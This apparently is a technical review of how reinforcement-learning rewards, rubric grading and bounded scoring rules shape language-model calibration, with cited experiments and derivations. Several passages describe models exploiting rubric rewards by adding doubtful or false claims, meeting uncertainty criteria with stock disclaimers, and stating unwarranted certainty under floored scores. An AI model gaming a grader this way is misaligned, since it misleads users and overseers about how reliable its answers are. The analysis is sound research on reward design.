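Suppose a model can add a claim that has probability p of being right. It gains w points if the claim is right and loses v points if it is wrong. As with answering a question under a penalty for errors, adding the claim pays when

p > v/(w + v).

If a right statement gains as many points as an error loses, a claim is worth adding when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the cancer-care rubric, where an error loses half as many points as a right statement gains, the threshold is one third. If a rubric has no penalties, any claim with some chance of being right is worth adding.

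A floor or ceiling changes this threshold depending on how many points the rest of the response has earned. The table uses w = v = 5, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 20.

| Points from the rest of the response | Reward without the claim | Reward if the claim is right | Reward if it is wrong | Adding the claim pays when p is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 | above 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 | above 29% |
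| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | above 0% |
| −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | above 0% |
| 18 | 18 | 20 | 13 | above 71% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | never |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 | never, but it costs nothing |

When a response has only 2 points left, a wrong claim can lose only those 2 points, so the model can raise its expected score by adding a claim that is more likely wrong than right. Once the score reaches the floor, a wrong claim no longer lowers it. The incentive to add doubtful claims is therefore strongest in responses that already score poorly.

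Near the ceiling, the model should be more cautious, because a right claim can add little and a wrong one still loses 5 points. Once the score before clipping is well above the ceiling, further claims don't change the reward, whether right or wrong. A ceiling changes the incentive only if a response can exceed it. That is possible with the fixed ceiling that Fu and colleagues placed on reward-model scores, but not with the upper limit in HealthBench's formula, because no response can earn more than all the positive points.

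These incentives affect whether a model makes a claim, but its stated confidence depends on how the grader treats hedging. If the grader gives full credit for "it may be appendicitis", a model that hedges every claim scores as well as one that hedges only the doubtful ones. If the grader accepts only a firm diagnosis, hedging loses points even when it is accurate. A rubric can include criteria for expressing uncertainty, and Akyürek and colleagues have a category for handling it. But if a criterion only requires an answer to mention uncertainty, a model can meet it with a standard disclaimer.

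### Models trained on rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. All the criteria in their data had positive weights, and 90.2% of the total weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the grader to verify correctness or check that the response left something out. This reward is close to one with no penalties, where adding a doubtful claim always raises the expected reward.

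The results on medical questions fit that prediction. With a strong grader, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

Three frontier models then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

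A weaker grader gave more false credit. On medical questions, the share of its newly awarded credit that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% late in training. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Better grading therefore reduced false credit, but it couldn't add penalties that the rubric lacked. The researchers describe the link between presence criteria and false claims as a correlation, because they didn't train a model on a rubric with more penalties.

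A model could make more false claims without becoming worse calibrated if it accurately labeled each doubtful claim it added as doubtful. Gunjal and colleagues report gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over a reward based on a simple rating, along with better accuracy on a science test. Their main results, like those of Mahmoud and colleagues, don't include a measure of calibration.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a bound on calibration. Fu and colleagues varied the bound but measured which answers a judge preferred, while Leng and colleagues measured calibration but changed how confidence affected the reward. In the rubric experiments, the reward was always bounded. A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same rubric with negative criteria. The reward would be the signed total for one copy, a rescaled total for another, and the total with a floor at zero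 for the third. The test would compare the false claims each copy makes and the confidence it states in them.

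## Measured overconfidence after reinforcement learning

In theory, a right-or-wrong reward pushes a model's answer probabilities towards certainty and does not constrain its stated confidence. Researchers have found that post-trained models (those trained further after pretraining) are clearly more overconfident than the pretrained models they came from. But further reinforcement learning often lowers expected calibration error (ECE), because many models are already close to certain when it begins, so their accuracy can rise much more than their confidence.

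### Early results from RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. It plots the probability that GPT-4 gave each lettered option on part of MMLU against how often that option was right. The commonly cited expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF.

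GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 comes from a plot that counts all four answer options, which lowers the number. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and always puts 100% on its choice. The gap between confidence and accuracy for the chosen options is 0.15. The other three options get 0%, but each is right 5% of the time on average, so their gap is 0.05. The ECE is then ¼ × 0.15 + ¾ × 0.05 = 0.075, whereas counting only the chosen answers would give 0.15. GPT-4's figure could therefore reflect more overconfidence than the same figure in a study that counts only chosen answers. It also covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from RLHF.

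A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that a model they trained with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated. They largely fixed this by raising the temperature, a number T that divides the log-odds between any two options. At T = 2.5, a probability of 99% on one of two options becomes 86%. The same temperature worked on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had multiplied the log-odds by a fairly uniform factor and kept most of the information in them.

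An idealised case shows how this can happen. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A its actual chance p of being right and answer B the rest, and raters always choose the right answer. If the reward model knows only these overall frequencies, it scores A higher than B by ln(p/(1 − p)). Under a KL penalty with price β, the optimal log-odds are

ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)) = (1 + 1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)),

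so a temperature of 1 + 1/β restores every probability exactly. With a right-or-wrong reward, training instead adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds, and no single temperature undoes that for every p. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 5 brings the optimum back to 62% for an answer with an actual chance of 60%, but only to 95% for one with a chance of 99%. Kadavath and colleagues themselves warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature can't fix.

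A pretrained model can also help recalibrate a post-trained model without labeled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that this method lowered GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.212 to 0.070, using the much smaller Gemma-3-12B as the pretrained model. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.252 to 0.054.

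Another option is to ask the model how sure it is instead of using its token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the stated confidence of RLHF models was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the ECE. Both were measured after training, so this doesn't show that RLHF improved stated confidence. The ranking also doesn't hold for all later models. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six post-trained open models about proposed answers. In all six, stated percentages had a higher ECE than the probability of the token for "true".

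### From pretrained to post-trained models

Those six models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three set-ups on MMLU to separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. They gave the pretrained and post-trained versions of each model the same plain-text prompt, then gave the post-trained version a prompt with the usual markers for user and assistant turns. The table shows the ECE averaged over the six models.

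| Confidence signal | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the option letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, such as "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

For the last three rows, the models judged each option separately. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.75. This makes those rows hard to compare with the first.

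Post-training accounts for most of the increase in every row. The chat format adds a little more, so it is a contributing cause at most. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% between the first set-up and the last, which would have narrowed the gap if confidence had stayed the same. Post-training combines several methods and kinds of data, so these comparisons can't show whether a reward caused the increase.

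Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. By their measure, which groups answers by meaning, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained only with log loss, were better calibrated. Calibration therefore worsened in the preference-training step, though that step changed the training data as well as the loss.

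### What GRPO changes when a model is already certain

Ma and colleagues directly measured the calibration of Qwen3-8B before and after RLVR with GRPO, using eight attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME competition. Accuracy improved, but their measure of calibration error, PCE, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model's average confidence started at about 0.88, so it had room to rise faster than accuracy.

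The experiment by Xie and colleagues left little such room. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples for 1,600 steps each, using a different method for each. For questions with fixed options, they measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen option. For mathematics and trivia, they asked whether the model's answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table gives averages over seven tasks.

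| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. These averages don't support that for GRPO, which lowered ECE and barely changed AUROC. DPO did lower AUROC, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Both methods left the model far worse calibrated than supervised fine-tuning did, but the starting model was already poorly calibrated. When its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, were sorted by confidence and split into ten equal groups, its confidence was practically 100% in nine of them, although accuracy in those nine ranged from 65% to nearly 100%.

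The effect of the right-or-wrong reward is clearer on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Here GRPO gave a reward of 1 when the model correctly judged whether an answer was right, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is then to say with full certainty "Yes" when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being right and "No" when it has less. The table shows five of the ten groups from the test, again sorted by confidence. Each cell gives the share of answers that were right, followed by the model's average confidence.

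| Group | Starting model | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 24% right, 23% confident | 17% right, 0% confident | 15% right, 23% confident |
| 4 | 34% right, 98% confident | 30% right, 0% confident | 23% right, 31% confident |
| 5 | 45% right, 100% confident | 44% right, 1% confident | 44% right, 46% confident |
| 6 | 59% right, 100% confident | 67% right, 96% confident | 64% right, 64% confident |
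| 8 | 82% right, 100% confident | 89% right, 100% confident | 91% right, 86% confident |

Before training, the model's confidence jumped towards 100% for answers that were right only about a third of the time. After GRPO, the jump came at about 50%, as expected from the reward. Average confidence fell from 72% to 50%, slightly below the accuracy of 54%, so the model was no longer overconfident on average. But its ECE was still 0.19. Confidence was almost zero in the less confident half of the answers, of which 24% were right, and almost 100% in the other half, of which 85% were right. A right-or-wrong reward on a yes-or-no judgement thus produces unwarranted certainty in both directions, which can't be seen from the average of confidence minus accuracy.

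This is close to a test of log loss against a right-or-wrong reward, since the starting model, data and number of steps were the same. The comparison isn't exact because supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right label every time, while GRPO learns from the model's own attempts and usually rescales their rewards within each group.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a repair

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the supervised run also tests whether calibration can be repaired afterward. The run cut the ECE by almost four-fifths without lowering average accuracy.

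Fine-tuning on the solutions that come with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the model's accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%. The researchers therefore had the model write its own solutions and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, which raised accuracy to 94.6%. To train the model to judge its own answers, they used a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it had to learn when to say "No".

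The repaired confidence was also more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that did so only when the model's confidence in its trivia answer fell below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the starting model's lookup rate rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its answers had intermediate confidence. The repaired model's rate rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the repaired model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking them up for every question.

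Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven kinds of task, so their results don't show how far the repair carries over to others. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, January 2026) gives some evidence that it can. Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation, then tested each model on the dataset it had trained on and on another of the same general kind. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, including the six with datasets the model had not trained on.

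### Commitment to an answer during reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues also trained each model with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the final decision, such as "Safe" or "B". The table shows their results averaged over the 12 combinations, and its last row is for a correction they propose.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
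| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with a separate loss on the decision | 86.3% | 0.085 |

GRPO lowered the ECE in every combination, but mostly by raising accuracy. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate. After GRPO, the average error rate was 0.140 and the ECE was 0.133, so the models were still close to always being 100% confident.

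The models in this comparison differ in more than the reward. The supervised models gave their decision immediately, because the datasets contain no reasoning to imitate, while the GRPO models reasoned first. A model that reasons first has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes its decision, so the probability of the final token may show only how clearly the reasoning points to that answer.

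Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 100%. The final token therefore depended almost entirely on the reasoning before it, rather than on a separate assessment of the question.

They also sampled 64 responses to each question from the starting models. Between 95% and almost 100% of the responses gave the final decision a probability above 99%. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so even a reward that favoured moderate confidence would have had few such responses to reinforce.

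Measuring confidence over whole responses could give a different result from measuring it at the final token. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a question reason their way to A and 40% to B, each with a final-token probability near 100%. The share of attempts that reach each answer can be well calibrated even when the final-token probability is badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues used this kind of measure and found that pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned, so the choice of measure can even determine whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident.

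The correction in the table keeps the GRPO reward for the reasoning and applies log loss to the decision token. This loss trains the model to put all its probability on the decision if it is right, and to spread its probability evenly over the n options if it is wrong. Both versions reason first, so comparing the correction with plain GRPO isolates the effect of how training treats the decision token. The correction's lower ECE shows that reasoning doesn't make overconfidence at that token unavoidable.

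The correction still has a bias of its own. When a decision has probability p of being right, the loss is lowest at a confidence of

p + (1 − p)/n.

With two options and p = 70%, that is 85%. The corrected loss therefore still rewards some overconfidence, though less than complete certainty.

### Rival explanations for stated confidence

Stated confidence can be too high for reasons that have little to do with rewards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that Xiong and colleagues (2024) suggested models imitate the way people express certainty. This fits the results for pretrained models, whose stated percentages were already much worse calibrated than the probabilities they gave to "true". Imitation can explain the further rise in ECE after post-training only if post-training strengthened the imitation, for example through demonstrations written in a confident tone.

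Models also assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same question and answer, with the answer once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's. They tested all four answer options, so the answer in the assistant's turn was often one that the model wouldn't have chosen. The table gives the average increase in confidence when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's.

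| Confidence signal | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "true" | +16 points | +0.10 | +8 points | +0.08 |
| Stated percentage | +18 points | +0.18 | +11 points | +0.09 |
| Stated phrase | +27 points | +0.26 | +22 points | +0.11 |

The effect also appeared on school mathematics, common misconceptions and open-ended questions. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. They recommend moving the answer to the user's turn before asking the model to rate its confidence, which requires no retraining.

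This bias can explain only part of the overconfidence. The four options exclude one another, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the answers came from the user, the totals still averaged 135% to 243%, depending on the signal, compared with 198% to 315% when they came from the assistant. The experiment doesn't show which stage of training created the bias. Reinforcement learning may not be the source, since Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that pretrained models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible.

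Excessively high stated confidence can be hard to correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models begin reinforcement learning with their stated confidence concentrated in a narrow range. Training then rarely samples other values, even when the reward would favour them. Yaldiz and colleagues found the same obstacle for token probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning taught the reasoning models to use a wider range of stated confidence and improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

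The clearest evidence that the reward itself affects calibration comes from experiments that change only the reward. Damani and colleagues, for example, compared rewards with and without a Brier term. Tan and colleagues varied the reward along a spectrum and found that models were relatively overconfident when trained with rewards near one end and relatively underconfident near the other. Both experiments concern stated confidence. The comparisons of token probabilities by Xie, Yaldiz and their colleagues also change how the model learns or whether it reasons, so they are weaker evidence about the reward alone.

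### Frontier models in 2026

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures for recent releases including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPT-4 report was an earlier exception that did include such figures. Independent researchers can measure the stated confidence of released models, but usually not that of the pretrained versions. They can therefore show how overconfident a released model is, but usually not which stage of training made it so.

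The degree of overconfidence varies between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of models that answer questions from evidence, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. Both models now have successors.

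*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort. Two models had a better Brier score than the human tester, so training for high accuracy doesn't always leave stated confidence worse than a person's.

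Calibration also depends on the task. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models in July to match three short texts to the ages and genders of their writers. When the texts came with no description of their source, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time and stated 64% confidence, a much smaller gap than in the September audit. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 94% accuracy and 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and stated 88% confidence. Every trial used the same three texts, so these figures are weak evidence about the models in general. Five of the six models were also not right more often when they were more confident, so a small average gap can be a coincidence.

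Models can be much further off when they predict whether they will solve a problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) asked one model to estimate its chances of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its ECE was 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every conjecture.

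The model's estimates were far too high, but they still helped to rank the conjectures (AUROC 0.71), so someone could use them to decide which to try first. The model solved two of the 42 conjectures to which it gave a 50 to 59% chance, and three of the eight to which it gave 80 to 89%. The researchers observed that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction to a simpler problem for a full proof. Measuring calibration on individual exam answers wouldn't reveal this error in the model's judgment of its own progress.

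## Floors, caps and limited liability in confidence scores

Trainers who use the log score to reward honest confidence have to bound the score, because a wrong answer given with 100% confidence would otherwise receive a reward of minus infinity. Some bounds barely weaken the incentive for honesty. Others look nearly the same in code but give a model the highest expected reward for claiming certainty, even when it is less than certain.

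### Shifting and stretching a score

Multiplying a proper score S by a positive constant a and adding a constant b leaves the best report unchanged, because the expected reward, a·E[S] + b, is highest where E[S] is highest. The best report also stays the same if the amount added depends on whether the answer is right.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a clipping level of 0.001, so rescaling their log score linearly to between −1 and 1 means multiplying it by about 0.29 and adding 1. A wrong answer then earns 0.33 at 90% confidence and 0.80 at 50% confidence, so the model still loses reward by overstating its confidence, even though both rewards are positive.

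When the model can skip a question, the added constant changes whether it should answer, but not what confidence it should state. If skipping earns 0, answering is never better than skipping under the raw log score, which is never above 0. After the rescaling, an honest answer earns at least 0.80 on average, so the model should always answer.

Truncation raises scores that fall below a limit up to that limit and leaves the others unchanged. This changes how much a confident report gains when it is right relative to how much it loses when it is wrong.

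### Clipping the report or the score

Suppose a trainer wants no log score to fall below ln ε. One method clips the report q to between ε and 1 − ε before scoring it. If q̃ is the clipped value, the expected score is

p ln q̃ + (1 − p) ln(1 − q̃),

which is highest when q̃ is as close to p as the limits allow. For any p between the limits, honesty is the only best report. If p is above 1 − ε, every report from 1 − ε to 100% ties for best, including the honest one.

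The other method leaves the report alone and floors the score at ln ε. For a report above 1 − ε, the expected score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln ε.

Only the first term depends on q, and it rises all the way to q = 1. The best report in this band is therefore 100%, which earns (1 − p) ln ε. Let r = 1 − p be the chance of error. For r above ε, certainty beats honesty when

r ln ε > (1 − r) ln(1 − r) + r ln r,

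which rearranges to

ln(r/ε) < −(1 − r) ln(1 − r)/r.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the right-hand side is close to 1. Certainty therefore wins when the chance of error is below about e·ε, or 2.7 times the clipping level. Solving the inequality numerically gives slightly higher thresholds for p than this approximation:

| ε | Lowest possible score | Stating 100% is best when p is above |
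| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 99.7% |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 97.3% |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 87.3% |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 76.1% |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | 50% |

Average scores on either side of the threshold for ε = 0.01 confirm the result:

| Actual chance p | Honest report | Stating 100%, report clipped | Stating 100%, score floored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −0.325 | −0.470 | −0.461 |
| 97% | −0.135 | −0.148 | −0.138 |
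| 98% | −0.098 | −0.102 | −0.092 |
| 99% | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.046 |

With the floored score, the best report is 97.3% when the true chance is 97.3%, but 100% when the true chance is 97.4%. A report between 97.4% and 100% is never the best. By symmetry, the best report is 0% when the true chance is below about 2.7%.

Clipping the report avoids this jump because it removes both the extra gain and the extra loss from a bolder claim, whereas the floor removes only the extra loss.

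A cap alone has the opposite effect and makes the model underconfident. If no score can exceed ln 0.9, stating a confidence above 90% doesn't raise the score when the model is right, but still lowers it when the model is wrong. The model should then state 90% whenever its actual chance of being right is higher.

### A floor that makes certainty best above 50%

The score 1 − 4(q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is a shifted and stretched Brier score. It is proper and runs from −3 to 1, and a report of 50% always earns 0. A trainer might decide that no answer should earn less than nothing, and pay

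max(0, 1 − 4(q − c)²).

Any report q of 50% or more now earns 0 when the answer is wrong, so its expected score is p(1 − 4(1 − q)²), which rises with q and reaches p at 100%. Among reports below 50%, the best is 0%, with an expected score of 1 − p. The best report is therefore 100% when p is above 50% and 0% when p is below 50%. The table shows the effect at p = 70%.

| Score | q = 50% | q = 70% | q = 90% | q = 100% |
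| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − 4(q − c)² | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.20 |
| The same with a floor at 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

At p = 51%, stating 100% earns 0.51 under the floored score, and an honest report earns 0.02.

A less severe limit distorts reports over a narrower range of probabilities. If the Brier penalty can't exceed C, the average penalty is (1 − p)C for reporting 100% and p(1 − p) for reporting p, as long as the report of p doesn't reach the limit. The penalty for reporting 100% is smaller when p is above C. Limiting the penalty to 0.9 therefore makes 100% the best report when p is above 90%. Any limit of 0.5 or less, including the 0.25 limit set by the floor in the example, makes 100% the best report for every p above 50%.

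By contrast, a floor at 0 does not change 1 − (q − c)², another proper version of the Brier score, because that score never goes below 0. A floor can therefore distort the incentive only if the score could otherwise fall below it.

### Truncated log scores in exams and forecasting

Exam researchers faced the problem of bounding the log score decades before language models. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) studied scoring systems in which a student maximises the expected score "if and only if" the student reports honest probabilities. The log score meets this requirement, but it gives a student who assigns zero probability to the correct answer a score of minus infinity, which a teacher can't record as a mark.

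A truncated log score solves that problem. It gives 1 + log₁₀ q, where q is the probability the student assigned to the correct option, but gives −1 whenever q is 1% or less. Certainty in the correct option scores 1, and certainty in a wrong one scores −1. This is the floored score with ε = 0.01, shifted and rescaled. On a question with two options, a student who is more than about 97.3% sure gets a higher expected score by claiming certainty, so the truncated score no longer meets the requirement of Shuford and colleagues near the extremes.

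Ye and colleagues prove that their floored log score, which has ε = 0.001, fails in the same way. Their counterexample is an event with two outcomes, one of which has a chance δ below 0.001. Giving that outcome zero probability earns −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ) more on average than an honest forecast. The exact thresholds above show that the failure also occurs at chances above 0.001, up to about 0.0027.

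The distortion can add up when an event has many outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes one outcome has a 98.6% chance and each of seven others has a 0.2% chance. Stating 100% for the favourite scores 0.004 higher on average than the honest forecast, even though the forecaster sees a 1.4% chance of being wrong.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, bounds its log score for numerical questions by adding a uniform density of height 0.01 to every forecast before scoring it, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The equivalent for a yes-or-no question would be to score 0.98q + 0.01, where q is the submitted probability. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then does best by submitting the q that makes this adjusted figure equal p. For a belief of 90%, that is 90.8%. The overstatement grows steadily to one percentage point at p = 99%, where the best submission reaches 100%. If forecasters make the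 best submission, the adjusted figures match their beliefs in this range.

### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, describes clipping the report on both sides, but its printed formula clips only from below. The reward is ln(max(q, ε)) for a right answer and ln(min(1 − q, 1 − ε)) for a wrong one. Since min(1 − q, 1 − ε) equals 1 − max(q, ε), the second expression also applies only the lower limit to the report, and a wrong answer at 100% would still receive ln 0.

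This is probably a misprint, because a reward of minus infinity can't be rescaled to between −1 and 1. Someone reimplementing the method could easily make the wrong correction by changing the second term to ln(max(1 − q, ε)), which removes the infinity but produces the floored score. To match the description, they would need to clip q to both limits before taking logarithms.

Whether the trainer clips the report or the score hardly matters in the experiment, because the model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. With either method and ε = 0.001, stating 10 instead of 9 increases the expected score only when p is above 97.8%. The size of ε has more effect. With clipped reports, the threshold is about 96% for ε = 0.01 and 99% for ε = 0.000001.

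A coarse scale also means the best report isn't always the nearest available number. At p = 97%, the model should state 9, although 10 is closer. Tan and colleagues prove that, for a family of proper rewards, the best choice on such a scale is the allowed value just above or just below the true probability.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with PPO on TriviaQA and kept the model's answers fixed, so it couldn't increase its reward by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0. They tested the trained model on new trivia questions and on two multiple-choice datasets it hadn't trained on, and repeated the trivia experiment with four other models.

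| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trivia | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trivia | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical exam questions | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
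| Llama-3-8B, common-sense questions | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Llama-3-8B mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or more before training and used a much wider range afterwards. Its accuracy on trivia stayed at 63%. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but was worse at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.82). The gains from training carried over well to medical questions, but on common-sense questions only the AUROC improved.

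In a harder task, the model listed several answers to each question and gave a confidence for each. Training on that task lowered the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082. A model trained only on single answers reached 0.178 on the same task, so part of the skill transferred between formats.

These results show that a bounded log score can teach a model well-calibrated confidence. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of the bound, because every run used the same ε. Comparing clipped reports with floored scores would need a finer scale, such as whole percentages, and a larger ε.

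### Limited liability in contracts

Economists study a similar problem when one party pays another for information. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, consider an employer who offers an agent a menu of contracts, each specifying a payment for every outcome. Under limited liability, every payment must be zero or more, so the agent never has to pay the employer. Without this condition, the employer could often pay nothing on average and leave the agent with all the risk.

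Such a menu is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. An agent who picks the contract it expects to pay the most reveals something about its beliefs. The employer could instead ask for the agent's beliefs and assign the contract with the highest expected payment given those beliefs, so the agent does best by reporting honestly.

Limited liability in this sense doesn't create an incentive to overstate confidence, because the employer designs the contracts so that payments never fall below zero, and the agent chooses among the payments as they stand. For example, adding 3 to the score 1 − 4(q − c)² gives payments between 0 and 4, and honest reporting remains optimal. The incentive to overstate arises when the employer announces a score that includes losses and then cancels the losses below a floor, because the boldest reports benefit most.

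The employer may need to give the agent a reason to do research, as well as a reason to report honestly. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, with peer grading in classrooms as their main application. A student can report the average mark without reading the work, or read it and form a better estimate. They look for the scoring rule that maximises the extra payment the student can expect from reading, with all payments between 0 and 1.

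When the report concerns a single quantity, the optimal rule needs only two contracts, one for reports above the prior belief and one for reports below it. A plot of the better contract's expected payment against the student's belief consists of two straight lines that meet at the prior and, after a suitable shift, form a V.

The shape follows from how research increases the expected payment. Under any proper rule, the expected payment for an honest report is a convex function of the belief, so its graph is straight or bends upwards. Research spreads the belief around the prior, which raises the expected payment more when the graph bends more there. The bound on payments limits the total bend, so the best rule puts all of it at the prior.

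Suppose a yes-or-no event has a prior probability of 50%. The optimal rule pays 1 if the agent names the correct side and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, research that moves the agent's belief to 40% or 60% raises its expected score by 0.1. Under the quadratic score 1 − (q − c)², which has the same bounds, the same research raises it by only 0.01. Research that reveals the outcome raises the expected score by 0.5 under the optimal rule and by 0.25 under the quadratic score.

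The two contracts become unequal when the prior isn't 50%. For example, suppose a model is right 80% of the time and must say whether an answer is more or less reliable than usual. One optimal rule gives a reward of 0.25 for "more reliable" if the answer is right and 1 for "less reliable" if it is wrong. Without further information, both choices have an average reward of 0.2. If checking the answer moves the chance that it is right to 70% or 90%, the average reward rises to 0.2625.

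The V-shaped rule is only weakly proper, since every report on the same side of the prior gets the same score. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny share of a strictly proper rule makes the honest report the only optimal one. But the incentive would be weak for a model in training. With a 1% share of the Brier score, changing a report from 90% to an honest 70% would raise the expected score by only 0.0004.

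The optimal rule also depends on assumptions about how the agent gathers information. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) limits the expected payment rather than each individual payment, which makes the log score admissible. When the agent's information is known exactly, Chen and Yu find an optimal rule whose expected payment, as a function of the agent's belief, has a single kink at the prior. When the agent can keep collecting small pieces of evidence, the quadratic score is optimal in one setting and the log score in another.

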